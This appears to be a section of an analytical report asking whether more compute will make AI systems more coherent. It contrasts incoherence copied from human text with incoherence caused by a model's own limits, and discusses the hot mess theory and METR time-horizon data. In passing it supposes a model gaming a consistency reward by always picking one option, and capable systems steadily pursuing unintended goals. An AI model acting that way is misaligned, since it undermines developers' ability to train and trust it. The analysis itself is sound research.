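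A fourth corpus could test the loophole in the original prediction. It would contain only consistent answers but vary how often each kind of choice appears. If the gap changed with those frequencies, the error would come from a limited model that had adapted to its most common problems, as Dasgupta and colleagues' network did.

The experimenter could then fine-tune all the models on the same instruction data to address the disagreement about fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only brings out biases a model already has, the gaps should widen in opposite directions for models trained on the human-direction and reversed corpora, and stay near zero for models trained on the consistent one. If the instruction data add a bias of their own, all three groups should shift in the same direction.

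## What each cause implies for the forecast that more compute brings coherence

The forecast that AI systems will become coherent extends the resource-rational account of human error to machines. It has three premises.

1. Today's systems are incoherent because they have too little computation.
2. Future systems will have much more.
3. The added computation will remove the errors that the shortage caused.

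It follows that future systems will be much more coherent than today's.

If a model copied its incoherence from human text, more compute need not remove it. Someone may judge a vivid combination of events more likely than one of its parts because checking takes effort. If a model learned this habit from the person's writing, its error comes from the person's limits rather than its own.

If the model's own limits cause the incoherence, the model really does lack an ability, but more compute may still not provide it. For example, larger versions of GPT-3 and Llama were no better than smaller ones at inferring "B is A" after learning "A is B". An agent that works on longer tasks also has more chances to make a mistake that it never corrects.

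### Two systems with the same score

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the cause matters. Let a system's measured incoherence be

I = c + l/g,

where c is the copied part, l is the part its limits cause today, and g is the growth in compute, which is 1 today. Two systems both score 0.25. For System A this is 0.05 + 0.20, and for System B it is 0.20 + 0.05. With ten times the compute, System A scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 and System B scores 0.20 + 0.005 = 0.205. The forecast is right about System A and mostly wrong about System B, although the two were indistinguishable at the start.

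Dividing by g favors the forecast. The violations in the Bayesian Sampler shrink roughly this way once a judge recalls many cases, but the typical size of a random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts. Under that rule, System A would score 0.113.

The model also holds the copied part constant, but a system that gets better at predicting people should copy them more exactly. Suppose people score 0.25 on the same test, and the copied part is 0.25 times the share of the human pattern that the system has learned. System A has learned 20% of the pattern and System B has learned 80%. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the unlearned share by five.

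| Compute | A, copied part fixed | B, copied part fixed | A, copied part growing | B, copied part growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 times | 0.07 | 0.205 | 0.23 | 0.245 |
| 100 times | 0.052 | 0.2005 | 0.244 | 0.2485 |

When the incoherence copied from human text grows, both systems end up near the human score. System A improves for a while, reaching about 0.224 at three times today's compute, and then gets worse.

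The forecast for System A therefore depends on why the copied part of its incoherence is small. If its training text contained little inconsistency, the copied part should stay small. If instead System A predicts people poorly, the copied part will grow as its predictions improve.

This also makes the limit-caused part hard to estimate from two measurements. If the copied part is fixed, the drop from 0.25 to 0.07 is nine-tenths of l, and dividing it by 0.9 gives the correct value, l = 0.20. If the copied part is growing, the drop is only 0.02, and the same calculation gives 0.022, a ninth of the true value.

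### Whether copied incoherence is permanent

Copied incoherence need not be permanent, because a developer can change a model in ways other than adding compute. System B's score would fall from 0.25 to 0.07 at today's compute if a developer removed nine-tenths of its copied incoherence. System A needed ten times the compute to reach that score.

Prompting removed most of the fallacies that Koralus and Wang-Maścianica retested in GPT-3.5, but little of the anchoring that Kraishan measured. Likewise, changing the instruction data altered loss aversion but hardly changed the framing effect.

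Training on outcomes addresses copied incoherence more directly, because the model learns how often things happen instead of what people write about them. Suppose people give a new restaurant a 60% chance of surviving five years when asked about survival, and a 55% chance of closing in that time when asked about closing. A model that predicts their answers perfectly repeats both figures, which add up to 115%. Now suppose a developer trains the model on what happened to many restaurants. If 45% survived, then 55% closed, so the best predictions add up to 100%, even though the developer never taught the model the laws of probability.

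This works only where there is an outcome to check. In the disease problem, no later event shows whether it was right to take the certain program or the gamble. A developer could instead reward the model for choosing the same way under both wordings. But a model can earn that reward by always picking the first option, or by giving every yes-or-no question a probability of one half. The developer therefore also needs to reward the model for answering well.

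Limit-caused incoherence, for its part, can return after compute has reduced it. Let d be the amount of computation a task needs compared with today's tasks, so that

I = c + l·d/g.

With ten times the compute, System A scores 0.07 on today's tasks. If its users then give it tasks that need ten times as much compute, it scores 0.25 again. People tend to give more capable systems harder work, so a system could improve on every fixed test while its users see the same amount of incoherence.

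### Three ways to spend compute

The model treats compute as one quantity, but developers can spend it on predicting text, on reinforcement learning or on thinking.

Using more compute to predict human text reduces a model's own limits, but it also brings the model's answers closer to people's. This case is the least favorable to the forecast because the copied incoherence grows. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have fewer circular preferences but more human-like discounting, which fits both effects.

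Reinforcement learning with an automatic check can train a model out of mistakes copied from people when those mistakes lower its reward. The chess program Leela is an extreme case, because it learned only from its own games and cannot have copied its mistakes from people. But checks on programming give little guidance on how a model should weigh lives against risks, and a badly chosen reward can introduce new inconsistencies. Chat training may have done this when it made Llama 3.1 favor the word "no".

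Thinking does not change a model's parameters, so the model keeps whatever habits it copied from human text. The extra tokens help only if the model uses them to notice the problem, which may be why Kraishan found no reliable reduction in cognitive biases. In tests by Hägele and colleagues, longer reasoning was also associated with more erratic errors.

The mix of these three has changed in recent years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the length of tasks AI models can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. If that is right, some of the recent progress came from a shift of compute into reinforcement learning that developers cannot repeat indefinitely, and a forecast based on total compute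 would miss this.

### The argument that smarter systems are less coherent

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked on the study by Hägele and colleagues, argued that more capable systems will probably be less coherent. He noted that the usual story of a dangerous superintelligence assumes the system will be *supercoherent*, meaning far more consistent in pursuing its goals than any person or institution. But acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and it should be harder for a more complex system to satisfy, because a system that can do more things has more ways to work against itself. This reason is separate from both copying and limited computation.

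He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organizations. Five people then ranked these entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which he defined in several ways, including how well a single fixed set of goals would explain an entity's behavior. He did not tell the raters his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

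Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed greatly, so they may not have been judging the same thing. He also suggests that people may see well-motivated behavior as incoherent when they do not understand it. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look less coherent, because we can explain less of what it does.

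Critics also argue that a simple thing is easy to describe as pursuing a goal, but that the description may fail outside the thing's usual surroundings. An oak tree seems to pursue water consistently, but a thirsty oak will not learn to pull a nearby lever that dispenses water.

Another objection is that the survey's list may favor memorable organizations. Suppose cleverness and good management are unrelated among organizations in general. People remember the ones that are exceptionally clever or exceptionally well run, so the clever ones on the list will tend to look badly run. The survey would then show a negative relationship that does not exist outside the list.

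Even if the rankings are accurate, less coherent systems may achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 and a coherent fraction of 0.8 has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 and a fraction of 0.4 has an effectiveness of 40.

He also writes that he would change his mind if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, and that we should then worry about the more dangerous kind of misalignment. Mazeika and colleagues found that circular preferences dropped as models became more capable. This fits that pattern, but only on one narrow measure, because a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still act in ways that no single goal explains.

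### Why others expect consistency

Many of Sohl-Dickstein's critics think that developers will produce coherent systems because they are trying to. A system that loses track of its plan does its work badly, so companies that sell AI systems have every reason to train the fault away. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* found it hard to believe that researchers would propose that capable agents get less coherent, when the whole industry competes to make models stay coherent for longer.

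A member of Hägele's team, replying to a similar argument in the post, said that companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but don't particularly try to make the remaining errors either consistent or erratic.

Part of the disagreement is about what "coherence" means. Another commenter suggested separating *relative coherence*, how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could, from *absolute coherence*, its ability to put many things together. Google probably has less relative coherence than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can carry out far larger projects. Someone can accept Sohl-Dickstein's survey as a rough measure of relative coherence and still expect AI systems to pursue longer and more complicated plans.

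Pressure from companies is a good reason to expect less of the incoherence that spoils a product, but a weaker reason to expect less of the kind that nobody notices. A coding agent that forgets what it was doing loses customers. Another agent might prefer one hospital program when the report counts lives saved and a different one when it counts deaths. That agent may still please each customer, because each sees only one version of the report. Copied incoherence often goes unnoticed in this way, since the writers it came from did not notice it either.

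### Longer tasks as evidence of coherence

The best-known measurements of how well AI systems keep to a task come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Length matters because, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often seem to have the knowledge and skill for each step but to struggle with stringing many steps together.

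Suppose every hour of human work in a task carries the same probability e of a mistake that ruins the task. For a model with a horizon of h hours, (1 − e)ʰ = 0.5, so e is 16% at a 4-hour horizon and 1.7% at a 40-hour horizon. If longer horizons come from fewer uncorrected mistakes per hour, they are what we would expect to see as a system's own limits become less severe.

METR's latest update, from November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays its main figures from the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, so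 the slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons* has not yet appeared in this figure.

Measurements of long tasks are uncertain. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

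Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The calculation above, which gives every hour the same risk, is too simple for the same reason.

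Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report on the same update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The report attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

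Everyday research is less orderly than a test. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration*, which covers March to October 2026, that its agents' success rate on its own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Even on the shorter tasks, the rate stayed just below the 50% that defines a horizon, whereas METR's test put the horizon at about a week. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models.

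Ramez Naam, a commentator, takes such data as proof that METR's chart misleads. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests scored mechanically as pass or fail favor clear-cut tasks, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. His argument challenges the level and speed of progress more than its direction, since OpenAI's own success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months.

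Time horizons mostly measure incoherence that comes from a model's limits. A model whose preferences reverse with the wording of a choice can still write a program that passes its tests. System B could therefore get a much longer horizon from its extra compute while its copied incoherence stayed at 0.20. Longer horizons are decent evidence that compute and reinforcement learning reduce limit-caused incoherence on checkable work, but they provide very little evidence about the copied kind.

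### Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and erratic failure

An AI system can do harm by steadily pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, or by acting erratically where mistakes have serious consequences.

Hägele and colleagues divide statistical bias into two gaps, one between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and one between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They expect the first gap to shrink towards zero, along with the variance, as models become more capable. Where developers have specified the objective badly, that mistake would then account for most of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues agree with people who expect consistent systems that a very capable model would reliably pursue whatever its training rewarded. The two groups disagree mainly about what failures on hard tasks look like before models become that capable.

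If incoherence comes mostly from a system's limits, a wrong goal can be harmless for a while because the system cannot stick to it. More compute removes that protection without changing the goal. System A was obviously incoherent at 0.25 but had lost most of that incoherence after one tenfold increase in compute, so its earlier failures would have been a poor guide to its later behavior. This is a reason to doubt the idea, which Sohl-Dickstein finds somewhat reassuring, that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development and so would not surprise people.

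Erratic failures would also remain a problem. With an error rate of 1.7% per hour of human work, a company whose 1,000 agents each do an hour's worth can expect about 17 ruinous mistakes.

Incoherence copied from human text has different consequences, because many instances of a model share it. If 1,000 agents read a report that describes a decision in terms of deaths, their independent errors tend to cancel out, but a framing effect shifts all their choices in the same direction. Someone who knows about the effect could change the agents' choices by rewording the report. Asking each agent several times would not remove the effect, and more compute might not either.

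The remedy therefore depends on the cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related argument that Hägele and colleagues' measure groups together failures with different causes and fixes.

Copied incoherence gives little protection against a system that pursues a wrong goal. People are subject to framing effects and change their minds about delayed rewards, but they still build companies and fight wars that last for years. A system that copied these inconsistencies perfectly would be about as inconsistent as those people.
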